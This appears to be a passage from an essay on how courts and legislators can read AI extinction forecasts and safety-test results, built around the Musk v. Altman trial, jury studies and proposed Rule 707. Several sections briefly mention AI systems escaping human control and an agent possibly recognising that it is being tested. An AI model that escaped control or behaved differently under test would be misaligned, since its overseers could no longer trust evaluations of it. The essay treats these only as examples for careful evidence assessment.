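Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers disagreed about what the order barred. Molo had prepared a slide for Russell's testimony that referred to the risk of a catastrophic event. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Molo thought the order barred only numerical estimates of extinction. Gonzalez Rogers said that Russell could not discuss a catastrophic or extinction event at all.

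The order gave some support to each reading. The judge's reasons were mostly about probabilities, and Russell's fourth opinion, as the order summarises it, contains no number. But the judge had excluded the whole opinion.

Molo objected that it was "more than a little ironic" to keep scientifically accepted risks from the jury, and said that "we all could die because of AI" (NTD, *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*, 2026). Judge Gonzalez Rogers also found it ironic that Musk was building a company in the same field. She then told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", but added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day (Fortune, 2026).

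Jurors still heard a good deal about AI's dangers. According to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*, Russell spoke about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, and chatbot users whose emotional attachments lead to psychosis. He also said the first company to develop human-level AI would gain a very big advantage. Musk, who was not an expert witness, had already testified that AI "could also kill everyone".

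The jurors heard about extinction from Musk, one of the parties, but no expert told them how likely it was. Musk could describe his fears because they helped explain why he had founded OpenAI. Jurors who wondered how realistic those fears were had to supply their own number, as readers of vague probability words do.

On May 18, a nine-member advisory jury deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims. According to The Decoder (2026), the jurors answered only questions about the time limit, and Musk said he would appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk had sued in time was a question of fact (Fortune, 2026).

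The exclusion probably didn't affect that verdict, which depended on when Musk had learned enough to sue and not on the probability of extinction. On the question of timing, Microsoft's lawyer cross-examined Musk about a September 2020 post in which he called OpenAI "essentially captured by Microsoft".

### Did the exclusion keep relevant science from the jury?

Molo's complaint has some merit. OpenAI was founded partly out of fear of what advanced AI might do, and the judge had accepted Russell as an expert on AI's risks. A juror who heard only about biased algorithms and lost jobs might have wondered why anyone thought a charity should control the technology.

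To decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise, the jury needed to know what the founders feared and promised, not whether their fears were correct. Suppose a juror thought it 50% likely that OpenAI had broken its promise, and then learned that the risk of extinction was 10%, not 0.1%. The juror would have little reason to move from 50%, because the founders could have kept or broken their promise at either level of risk. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, but the emotional effect could be large. Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value.

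The phrase "scientifically accepted" also blurs the distinction between whether extinction is possible and how probable it is. Many AI researchers accept that it is possible, but they disagree enormously about its probability. The judge could have let Russell report both facts and add that there is no settled method for choosing among the estimates. That would have been more informative than silence, but OpenAI might then have wanted to call sceptics in reply, and the judge had repeatedly refused to allow "mini-trials" on side issues.

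The judge's worry that the number would prejudice the jury is reasonable but unproven. In most mock jury studies, people gave too little weight to impressive numbers, which is evidence against the fear that a probability will overwhelm jurors. But those participants were judging a stranger's guilt. An extinction forecast covers the jurors and their children, and no experiment has tested how that affects a verdict.

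The ruling also doesn't mean that courts in general reject p(doom) estimates. It doesn't bind other courts, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers was willing to reconsider it during the trial if one side raised the subject and so "opened the door" to a reply. Nor did she deny that AI is dangerous, telling Molo, "There are risks, sure."

The judge did not decide whether experts may give their own probability of catastrophe. The same order admitted a rather subjective percentage from C. Paul Wazzan, Musk's damages expert, who estimated that 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value was due to Musk's contributions. Wazzan had no standard formula, but derived the range from Musk's share of the early funding, the stake proposed for Musk in 2017, Musk's stake in his own AI company, and contributions other than money. OpenAI objected that Wazzan had picked convenient factors, and the judge left that for the jury to weigh.

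A forecaster could try to do the same. To use invented figures, suppose an expert testifies that companies have a 60% chance of building superintelligent AI by 2040, a 30% chance of losing control of it if they build it, and that there is a 20% chance that everyone dies if they lose control. Multiplying these gives a 3.6% chance of all three happening. OpenAI's lawyer could then ask about each step, and if the expert conceded that the 30% might be 10%, the total would fall to 1.2%.

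This would answer the hearsay objection, because the expert would be defending a personal estimate, but it might not satisfy Rule 702. The expert's three steps allow for their dependence on one another, unlike the prosecutor's figures in *People v. Collins*, but they could have just as little evidence behind them. Wazzan could draw on real investments and ownership stakes, but there is no similar record of civilizations losing control of AI.

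### Which number the legal question needs

If a court ever tries a case about AI safety, the probability it needs will depend on the claim, and an extinction forecast will help it decide very few legal questions.

| Legal question | Number that helps answer it | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Did the AI system cause this loss? | The probability that it did, given all the evidence | More than 50% |
| Should the company have foreseen this kind of harm? | The risk that was apparent beforehand | No fixed percentage |
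| Was the company negligent to skip a precaution? | The reduction in risk, multiplied by the loss | The cost of the precaution |

In most civil cases, the plaintiff has to show that a past fact is more likely than not. Suppose that 30 in every 10,000 firms using an AI bookkeeping agent have a data leak each year, compared with 20 in every 10,000 similar firms without it. A firm that used the agent and had a leak sues the developer. If the agent never prevents leaks, it caused about 10 of the 30, so without other evidence there is about a 33% chance that it caused this one, and the firm should lose. If the rate among firms using the agent were 50 in every 10,000, the agent would have caused about 30 of the 50, so the chance would be about 60% and the firm should win.

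A juror could misjudge either case, blaming the agent in the first because it raises the risk by half, or clearing it in the second because a firm's yearly risk is only 0.5%. Neither figure is the probability that the agent caused a leak that has already happened. Treating the 0.5% as that probability would be much like confusing the probability of A given B with the probability of B given A.

A harm can be legally foreseeable even if it is far less than 50% likely. A duty to take care usually depends partly on whether a reasonable person would have anticipated the general kind of harm that occurred. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman outside an English cricket ground. Players had hit balls out of the ground perhaps six times in about 30 years. The House of Lords accepted that such an injury was foreseeable, but held that the club had not been negligent because the risk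 was so small.

A forecast that can't prove the size of a risk might still help prove that a company knew about it. Suppose an outside researcher emails a developer that its agent has a 10% chance of leaking customers' data. The email is hearsay if a customer uses it to prove that the risk was 10%, but not if the customer uses it only to show that the developer had been warned. A judge would have to explain this difference to the jury, and some jurors would probably remember the 10% anyway.

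The kind of harm also matters. A developer that has read dozens of p(doom) estimates has been warned about extinction, but not about an agent that sends payments to fraudsters.

For negligence, some US judges use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank with nobody on board. A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

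where B is the burden, or cost, of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Since few precautions remove a risk entirely, it is more accurate to replace P with the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability.

Take an invented company whose AI agent makes payments. Without safeguards, there is a 2% chance each year of a $100 million fraud. The company could have a person approve large payments, and could then add a second approver:

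| Precaution | Yearly cost | Yearly risk | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approver | $500,000 | Falls from 2% to 1% | $1,000,000 |
| Second approver | $800,000 | Falls from 1% to 0.5% | $500,000 |

Under Hand's test, omitting the first approver is negligent but omitting the second is not. A lawyer could hide this by presenting the two as a package that costs $1.3 million and avoids $1.5 million in expected losses. The jury should therefore see the figures for each precaution separately.

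The example also shows why the 50% standard is easy to misapply. A juror who hears that fraud was only 2% likely may conclude that the company had no reason to act. But if the first approver halves the risk, the precaution is worth its cost whenever the original risk is above 1%. The juror therefore has to apply the 50% standard to the claim that the risk was above 1%, not to the chance of fraud.

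Judges usually tell juries to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and don't give them the formula. An expert who presents only a probability leaves jurors to work out what it means for the case. The expert would help them more by explaining what the precaution would have cost and how much it would have reduced the risk.

Hand's formula is of little use for extinction risk. Valuing each of eight billion lives at $10 million gives a loss of $80 quadrillion. At a probability of one in a million, a precaution that removed the risk would be worth $80 billion, and at one in a billion it would be worth $80 million. No expert can reliably tell those two probabilities apart. Nobody could sue after an extinction, so a court could consider the risk only beforehand, perhaps if someone asked it to stop a company from training a model.

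### Evaluation results as evidence

A test result should be easier to get before a jury than a forecast, because the testers can testify about what they did and the other side can examine the tasks or run them again. *Musk v. Altman* showed little about how a court would handle such evidence, since Russell offered no opinions on OpenAI's specific safety practices.

US judges do have some guidance. Baker and Hobart (2025), in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, give judges four sets of questions:

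- How is someone using the AI system, or proposing to use it in court, and did its designers intend that use?
- Does the judge or jury understand its strengths, limits and risks, such as bias?
- Is it authentic, relevant, reliable and material to the issue, and does its use comply with the law?
- Has a person, an algorithm or a combination of the two made a "judicial decision", and is there a record that a higher court can review?

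Baker and Hobart want judges to know which questions to ask rather than become experts on AI, and they warn that the field will have changed before their guide is in print. They wrote these questions for AI systems, but the first three also suit tests of those systems if a judge adapts them.

Suppose a customer says that an AI agent deleted thousands of files. The developer replies that the agent completed 1,000 test tasks without deleting anything it shouldn't have. A judge could first ask what the test was for. If the developer designed the test to compare how well models write software, the agent may have had few chances to delete files.

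The version of the agent matters just as much. Baker and Hobart note that the algorithm people use today will often differ from tomorrow's, and cite reports that Google adjusts its search algorithms 500 to 600 times a year. A test result from July may therefore be weak evidence about the version the customer used in October. Even if the version is the same, 1,000 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. At that rate, a customer who gave the agent 10,000 similar tasks could have had 30 failures.

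The usefulness of the test result also depends on what it is offered to prove. If the dispute is about whether the agent deleted the files, records of what it did on the customer's computer are much better evidence than its average performance. The test is more relevant to negligence, because it shows what the developer knew when it released the agent. A judge might reasonably admit the result as evidence of negligence and give it little weight in deciding whether the agent deleted the files.

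A party challenging a test needs more than its headline number. Criminal defence lawyers have had trouble getting more than that for forensic software. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), the prosecution relied on TrueAllele, a program that calculates likelihood ratios from mixed DNA samples. Its developer regarded the source code as a trade secret, and the defence had to go to a New Jersey appeals court for access. Without the code, a defence expert can question the program's published tests but can't look for programming errors those tests missed.

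For an AI evaluation, the equivalent material would be the tasks, the instructions to the model, the full transcripts, the grading method and any runs the testers discarded. A court can order a company to hand these over, under a confidentiality order if necessary. This material could make a real difference, as unpublished examples did in METR's review of Anthropic's risk report.

### Proposed Rule 707

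Lawyers can also offer an AI system's own output as evidence, such as a facial recognition match. Rule 702 applies if an expert relies on the output, but it may not apply if the witness only operated the system. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap and published a draft for comment in August 2025. The draft would have applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert.

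The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. According to the law firm Proskauer, the Justice Department argued that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed speculative future needs. Groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union replied that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

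Some critics feared that the new rule would make it easier to present AI evidence without an expert. Law professor Andrea Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to advance the proposal yet and revised it for further study. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine-generated evidence, which most commenters had found too broad. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Some commenters had suggested unbiased validation tests as such proof. The draft would also entitle the other side to reasonable notice.

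The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) explains that no version could take effect until more than three years after May 2026. Until then, judges must use the existing rules.

Most AI evaluations would fall outside draft Rule 707, because a human tester would normally testify about them. But many testers use another AI model to grade the results. If a company's lawyer offered those grades as evidence through an employee who didn't know how the grading model worked, the rule would probably apply. The company would then need to show how often the grading model makes mistakes.

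The draft might also apply to forecasts. Suppose Musk's lawyers had asked a chatbot for the probability that AI will cause human extinction and tried to show the jury its answer. The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't cover AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. But a chatbot's answer may just repeat published forecasts, so the hearsay rule might not stop the jury from seeing the same estimates that Russell could not pass on to them.

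A judge could still exclude the answer as irrelevant or under Rule 403. Under draft Rule 707, the lawyers would ordinarily also need an expert to explain why the chatbot's method of estimating extinction risk is reliable, and probably no one could do that today.

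## Training, instructions and a worked AI risk statement

Once a judge admits an AI risk figure, jurors still have to understand it. A court can prepare them with lessons, instructions or extra experts, and a legislature could do the same for its members. Whoever presents the figure can also rewrite it to make it harder to misread, which can work without any training. Far more trainee judges solved a DNA problem when they read counts instead of percentages.

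### What lessons achieve

In *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) tested whether an explanation helps people who misuse likelihood ratios. Participants watched videotaped expert testimony about a voice comparison, and only some of them heard the expert explain what a likelihood ratio means.

Morrison and colleagues report that 7 of the 232 participants who heard the explanation (3%) changed their odds by the stated ratio, compared with 2 of the 272 who did not hear it (0.7%). These counts leave out people who began at even odds and ended at the stated ratio, since they may only have repeated the expert's number. If the explanation had no effect, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Even if the effect is real, 97% of those who heard the explanation used some other ratio, although some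 may have had reasons to doubt the expert. Thompson and colleagues conclude that there is no convincing evidence that the explanation helped.

A longer lesson about facts did much better. Goodman-Delahunty and Hewson (2010), in *Improving jury understanding and use of expert DNA evidence*, tested Australians' knowledge of DNA evidence with multiple-choice questions. One or two weeks later, 470 of them served as jurors in an online murder trial based on a real transcript. As part of the expert's testimony, six of the seven groups received an 18-minute tutorial that began with simple definitions and built up to random match probabilities. Participants answered 24% of the questions correctly before the trial and 61% after the tutorial, and they could apply what they had learned to new questions.

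The tutorial also seems to have affected how jurors used the evidence. When the expert only spoke, the jurors who knew least about DNA were the most likely to convict. That difference disappeared when the expert also used visual aids.

The two experiments measured different things, so their results don't conflict. A juror can learn what a random match probability is and still not know how far to move from 10%. By analogy, a 20-minute briefing could probably teach a committee the difference between a forecast and a failure rate, but it would probably be too short to teach members to update their odds. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001), in *Teaching Bayesian reasoning in less than two hours*, found that short lessons raised the share of correct answers to updating problems from around 10% to around 90%. If a committee can't spare the time for such lessons, the presenter needs to do the arithmetic.

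Training may also help people spot overstated testimony. In *A Forensic Science Informational Video Can Help Mock Jurors*, participants read five examples of improper expert testimony. Those who had first watched a short training video rated the testimony and the expert lower. The researchers write in Route Fifty (2023) that the video did not make people distrust fingerprint evidence in general, which suggests that the lower ratings did not come from a general suspicion of experts. A similar video for legislators could use claims such as "it passed, so it is safe" as examples of overstatement, though nobody has tested such a video.

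Better education won't necessarily make partisan readers fairer. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) describes a study in which people with more scientific knowledge were more biased when evaluating information about climate change. If AI risk becomes as partisan as climate change, training could make some legislators better at defending what they already believe.

### Notes, checklists and deliberation

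Courts can also change how jurors work with evidence. The National Institute of Justice's *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2005) describes an unusually realistic test. Researchers formed 60 juries of eight from 480 people who had answered jury summonses in Delaware. Each jury watched a 70-minute film of a bank robbery trial and then deliberated.

The main evidence was a match between the defendant's mitochondrial DNA and two hairs in the robber's sweatshirt. People inherit this kind of DNA only from their mothers, so maternal relatives share it. The prosecution's expert said that about 6 men in the area would match, and the defence's expert said 57. Ten juries had no special aids, and the others had one or more of these:

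| Aid | How jurors used it | Effect on understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Taking notes | 88% took them | No gain for those who did |
| Questions to an expert | 22% asked any | No gain for those who did |
| Checklist | 85% reviewed it while deliberating | Better than jurors without one |
| Notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary | 92% said it helped | Better than jurors without one |

The gains from the checklist and the notebook are less certain than the table suggests. They appeared only after deliberation and only in some comparisons. Jurors with a notebook did better than those who could only take notes, but no group did significantly better than the juries with no aids. Jurors who used the checklist also did better than those who had it and ignored it, but that may be because they were more diligent.

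The checklist took jurors through the evidence one step at a time. It asked whether the sweatshirt was the robber's, whether the laboratory had read the DNA correctly and whether the samples matched. A "no" to any of these meant that the DNA could not help to identify the robber. Only then did the checklist turn to how many other men might match. A committee could use the same approach for an AI safety test:

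1. Did the testers use the version that people will use?
2. Do the test tasks resemble the real ones?
3. Would the testers have noticed a failure?
4. Can they rule out that the system recognised the test?
5. How many failures in real use would still be compatible with the result?

If the answer to any of the first four is "no", the committee should not rely on the failure rate, however small it is.

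Even in this realistic setting, many jurors accepted the defence lawyer's bad argument that the match was irrelevant because other men could have left the hairs. According to *Statistics in the Jury Box*, 40% agreed that the DNA evidence was "entirely worthless" for that reason. Far fewer seem to have committed the prosecutor's fallacy, perhaps 16% by the researchers' very rough estimate.

Hans reports that deliberation helped, especially for jurors with less formal education. One juror answered the defence's argument by pointing out that the 57 men would not all be six feet tall with a scar on their face. This correction is right because it combines the DNA with the other evidence. Legislators may miss such corrections if they each spend their hearing time questioning witnesses and never discuss the figure together.

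### Instructions and extra experts

General warnings to be careful with numbers seem to have little effect on jurors. Goodman-Delahunty and Hewson describe an earlier experiment in which a model instruction on DNA evidence, proposed by the Australian Law Reform Commission, had a negligible effect on how guilty mock jurors thought the defendant was. By contrast, specific error rates in a judge's instructions did reduce guilty votes in the fingerprint experiment by Garrett, Crozier and Grady. Telling a committee that a test misses 60% of unsafe models would therefore probably do more than telling it to treat AI tests with caution.

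Evidence on opposing experts is mixed. In an experiment by Levett and Kovera, reviewed by Hans, an opposing expert made mock jurors more sceptical of the first expert even when the first expert's research was good. In a study by Mitchell and Garrett, a defence expert neutralised fingerprint evidence by testifying that the print was too poor to judge or that it excluded the defendant. Testimony about methods and error rates was less effective. But in a 2024 experiment, a defence expert who described the limits of firearms research reduced the effect of the prosecution's testimony.

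A committee that invites one worried expert and one sceptic could therefore distrust both. It may learn more if the sceptic has to address the specific claim, for example by showing that a test omitted the tasks most likely to cause harm. Hans also relays a suggestion that opposing experts testify one after the other, which would make their answers easier to compare. The committee could ask both for the probability of the same event by the same date.

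Courts can instead appoint one neutral expert. In the Australian experiment, the judge told half of the jurors who heard the DNA expert that the court had appointed the expert, while the other half heard the same testimony from a prosecution witness. Jurors trusted the court's expert more. Those who knew more about DNA gave the evidence the same weight whoever had called the expert, so the appointment mainly influenced jurors who were less able to judge the evidence themselves.

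That extra trust is useful when a neutral expert explains how an AI evaluation works, but risky when the expert estimates the probability of a catastrophe. The two groups that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together gave probabilities of 20% and 0.12%. A court that appointed one person from either group would in effect choose which estimate the jury hears, and the jury might never learn that equally qualified people disagree.

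### Rewriting Hubinger's forecast

Evan Hubinger's forecast was a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. A careful editor can turn "the next decade" into "by September 2036", but only Hubinger can fill the other gaps:

| Element | What the forecast contains | What to ask Hubinger |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI kills all humans | Does it count if people use AI to do it? |
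| Conditions | None | What laws and safeguards does the figure assume? |
| Basis | Personal judgment | What is the main reason for the figure? |
| Range | A minimum | What is your best estimate, and how high could it reasonably be? |
| Disagreement | None | Who gives a much lower figure, and why? |
| What would change it | None | What could happen by 2030 that would double or halve it? |

The event needs clarifying because different dangers call for different laws. The feared routes to catastrophe that Axios lists include people using AI to make biological weapons and systems escaping human control. Restricting who can use a model might prevent the first but do nothing about the second. "Doom" is even vaguer, since Axios found that some people use it to mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilization.

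Listeners can't compare forecasts without knowing their conditions. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he expects humans to lose control permanently "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", Axios reports. Someone could fully agree and still give a lower figure than Hubinger's if they thought nobody would build superintelligence by 2036 or that alignment would improve first.

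The basis matters because people may assume that someone calculated the percentage. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that there is no set of similar past events to calculate it from. Saying so need not greatly reduce trust in the forecaster, since Gaertig and Simmons found that people did not think less of advisers for giving probabilities. The committee can also check a stated reason. For example, Hubinger said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, and a committee could ask the company whether that is true.

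"More than 10%" also needs an upper limit. On the climate panel's scale, it could mean anything from "unlikely" to "virtually certain". Dieckmann and colleagues found that people's wishes influence how they read an ambiguous range.

Legislators need to know who disagrees because expert opinion varies enormously. Axios cites the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy as putting the probability of doom at 99.99%, while the AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. A survey is a better guide to typical opinion than these extremes. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2% for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. AI causing human extinction by 2036 would be one such outcome, so the panel's median for it can't consistently be above 2%.

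Asking what would change the figure separates considered forecasts from slogans, and Rosenberg's two groups spent most of their effort on this question. The answers must also be consistent with one another. Suppose a forecaster starts at 10%, would move to 25% if a certain finding came by 2030, and gives that finding a 30% chance. If it doesn't come by then, the figure has to fall to about 3.6%, because 30% of 25% plus 70% of 3.6% is 10%. A forecaster who says "I'd stay at 10%" in that case has made a mistake that any committee member can point out.

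A statement for legislators could then read as follows, with italics for what Hubinger would have to supply:

> Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills every human being by September 2036 at *best estimate*, or *number* in 1,000. This assumes *conditions*. If the proposed law passes, the figure is *second estimate*. This is a personal judgment, and there are no past cases to check it against. The main reason is *reason*. The concern is future superintelligence, not today's models. Hubinger thinks the chance could reasonably be as low as *low figure* or as high as *high figure*, but finds values near *best estimate* the most plausible. *Name or group* puts it much lower, at *figure*, because *reason*. If *event* happens by *date*, Hubinger will raise the estimate to *figure*, and otherwise will lower it to *figure*.

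The first paragraph includes the second estimate because a legislator deciding how to vote needs to know what difference the law would make.

An expert report for a court needs the same information in more detail, because the other side will question every part of it. It could have seven parts:

1. The legal question, and how the probability helps to answer it.
2. The expert's own estimate, with the event, dates and conditions in one sentence. In *Musk v. Altman*, the judge excluded an opinion that relied on other people's estimates.
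3. Each step in the reasoning, with its probability and the evidence for it.
4. The range, and whether it reflects the expert's own doubt or disagreement among experts.
5. The strongest opposing view, and why the expert rejects it.
6. The expert's record on forecasts that people can already check. Sah, Moore and MacCoun found that confident but inaccurate advisers lost credibility once people saw their record.
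7. What would raise or lower the estimate.

The third part will probably attract the hardest questions. If the expert multiplies the probabilities of three steps to reach a total above 10%, each must be about 46%, or some must be higher to offset lower ones. Debating the evidence for each step's probability is more useful than debating whether 10% sounds frightening.

### Rewriting a clean test result

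An evaluation result is easier to repair because the testers have most of the missing information. Suppose a company tests an AI agent that manages files, and it has no failures in 300 trials. The company could truthfully report the numbers and still mislead people:

> Our AI agent passed all 300 safety tests, a failure rate of 0%. Customers can trust it with their files.

A better version would be:

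> In July 2026, testers gave version 4 of the agent 300 different file-management tasks in a simulated office. It deleted no files that it should have kept. This is evidence in the agent's favour, but 300 tasks are too few to reveal rare failures. An agent that wrongly deleted files in 1 task in 100 would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 300 without doing so. The result is therefore consistent with anything from no failures to about 10,000 in a million similar tasks. The testers did not try tasks longer than an hour, or users who set out to trick the agent, and they do not know whether the agent recognised that it was in a test. Passing does not show that the agent is safe for other work or that later versions will behave the same way. Nobody has measured how often an unsafe agent would pass.

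The first paragraph specifies the tasks because error rates depend heavily on them, as they did for fingerprint examiners who had to compare very similar prints. It also describes the tasks as "different" because repeating a few tasks many times may add little evidence.

The second paragraph begins by stating which way the evidence points, because otherwise a reader who sees a list of limitations may conclude that the test went badly. Most participants in the 2014 experiment by Martire and colleagues made that kind of mistake when the expert described weak evidence only in words.

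Shortening the next sentence to "we are 95% sure that the failure rate is below 1%" would reverse a conditional probability, as the prosecutor's fallacy does. The 5% is the chance of a clean record if the agent fails in 1 task in 100. The chance that the agent is that unreliable, given its clean record, also depends on how reliable such agents usually are.

The third paragraph lists specific blind spots because vague caution seems to have little effect. In the firearms experiments by Garrett, Scurich and Crozier, most of the cautious phrases changed nothing. A legislator who reads "the testers did not try users who set out to trick the agent" can ask for that test before the agent goes on sale.

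The last sentence is the most important one for a regulator, because a pass means little if unsafe agents usually pass too.

### What the repairs cost

The better version is about seven times as long as the misleading one, and people may not read it. The National Institute of Justice reported that some jurors in the mitochondrial DNA experiment complained of "technical overload" from details that neither side disputed. William Thompson, who has studied juries since the 1980s, told Perkins that presenting a likelihood ratio might take extra time in court. Kristy Martire said it is not yet clear whether any of the proposed solutions would work.

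Fewer than half of the readers in the experiment by Wintle and colleagues opened a linked scale, so moving the details to an appendix isn't enough. Putting the essentials first is safer, because some readers may stop there. For the file agent, the essentials fit into two sentences: "The agent made no serious errors in 300 simulated tasks. That is too few tasks to rule out thousands of errors in a million real tasks, and nobody knows how often an unsafe agent would pass."

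Some fixes conflict with each other. "10,000 failures in a million tasks" is easier to picture than "1%", but readers may remember it as the expected number rather than the upper limit. They might then dismiss the clean record, much as 40% of the Delaware jurors dismissed a DNA match after hearing that 6 or 57 men could have left the hairs. The defence lawyer had urged them to, so the counts may not have been the main cause. Giving the full range, from 0 to 10,000, makes clear that 10,000 is the upper limit, but it lets readers choose whichever end they prefer.

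The better version depends on the decision. A legislator setting a limit on failures needs the upper end of the range, while one comparing two agents needs both ranges in the same units. Naming experts who disagree makes the forecast more honest, but in the studies Gustafson and Rice reviewed, descriptions of scientific disagreement tended to reduce trust.

 Readers of an AI forecast may not react in the same way, so the presenter has to try the statement out on real readers.

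### Pretesting a statement

Drafters can pretest a statement by asking readers what they believe after reading it and comparing the answers with what the statement supports. Asking readers whether the statement is clear is simpler but unreliable. In the Australian experiment, jurors who rated the DNA evidence as easier to understand had learned less, and jurors' confidence in their verdicts was unrelated to their knowledge. Goodman-Delahunty and Hewson advise courts not to rely on such self-reports.

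For the file agent, this requires a case with a right answer. Readers learn that the agent is either reliable, wrongly deleting files in 1 task in 10,000, or unreliable, doing so in 1 task in 100. Earlier evidence suggests a 20% chance that it is reliable. Readers confirm that starting figure, read the statement and then give a new estimate of that chance.

A reliable agent has about a 97% chance of 300 clean trials, and an unreliable one has about a 5% chance, so the likelihood ratio is about 20. The odds should rise from 1 to 4 to 20 to 4, or 83%. Other answers suggest different problems:

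| Reader's new figure | Effective likelihood ratio | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | Ignored the result |
| 50% | 4 | Gave it too little weight, or doubts the testers |
| 83% | 20 | None |
| 95% (20 to 1) | 80 | Took the likelihood ratio for the final odds |
| 100% | No limit | Took a clean record as proof |

The starting figure should be well away from 50%, as Morrison and colleagues recommend, so that readers who only repeat the ratio give a wrong answer. They also recommend asking the same people before and after, and asking for odds instead of percentages. One of their reviewers objected that people are more familiar with percentages. That familiarity may matter more in a quick test with committee staff.

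A pretest can show whether readers understood the event, deadline, conditions and basis of Hubinger's forecast. It can't show how much they should change their beliefs, because the forecast has no likelihood ratio. Readers could also summarize the forecast in one sentence for a colleague. If several of them drop "more than" or add "without proper safeguards", as journalists did, the presenter knows which words to change.

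A small pretest can find common misreadings. If one reader in five misreads a sentence, a group of 15 has about a 96% chance of including at least one who does. Comparing two wordings takes far more people. A researcher needs about 300 readers for each version to reliably detect a drop in misreadings from 30% to 20%.

The test readers should resemble the statement's real audience. *Science in the jury box* (Hans, Kaye and colleagues, 2011) found that jurors with more education and more courses in mathematics and science understood the DNA evidence better. A statement that a committee's lawyers understand may therefore still confuse a jury.

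After each round, the presenter should change the sentence that caused the most serious misreading and test the new version on different people, because readers who have discussed one draft know what the next one is supposed to mean.
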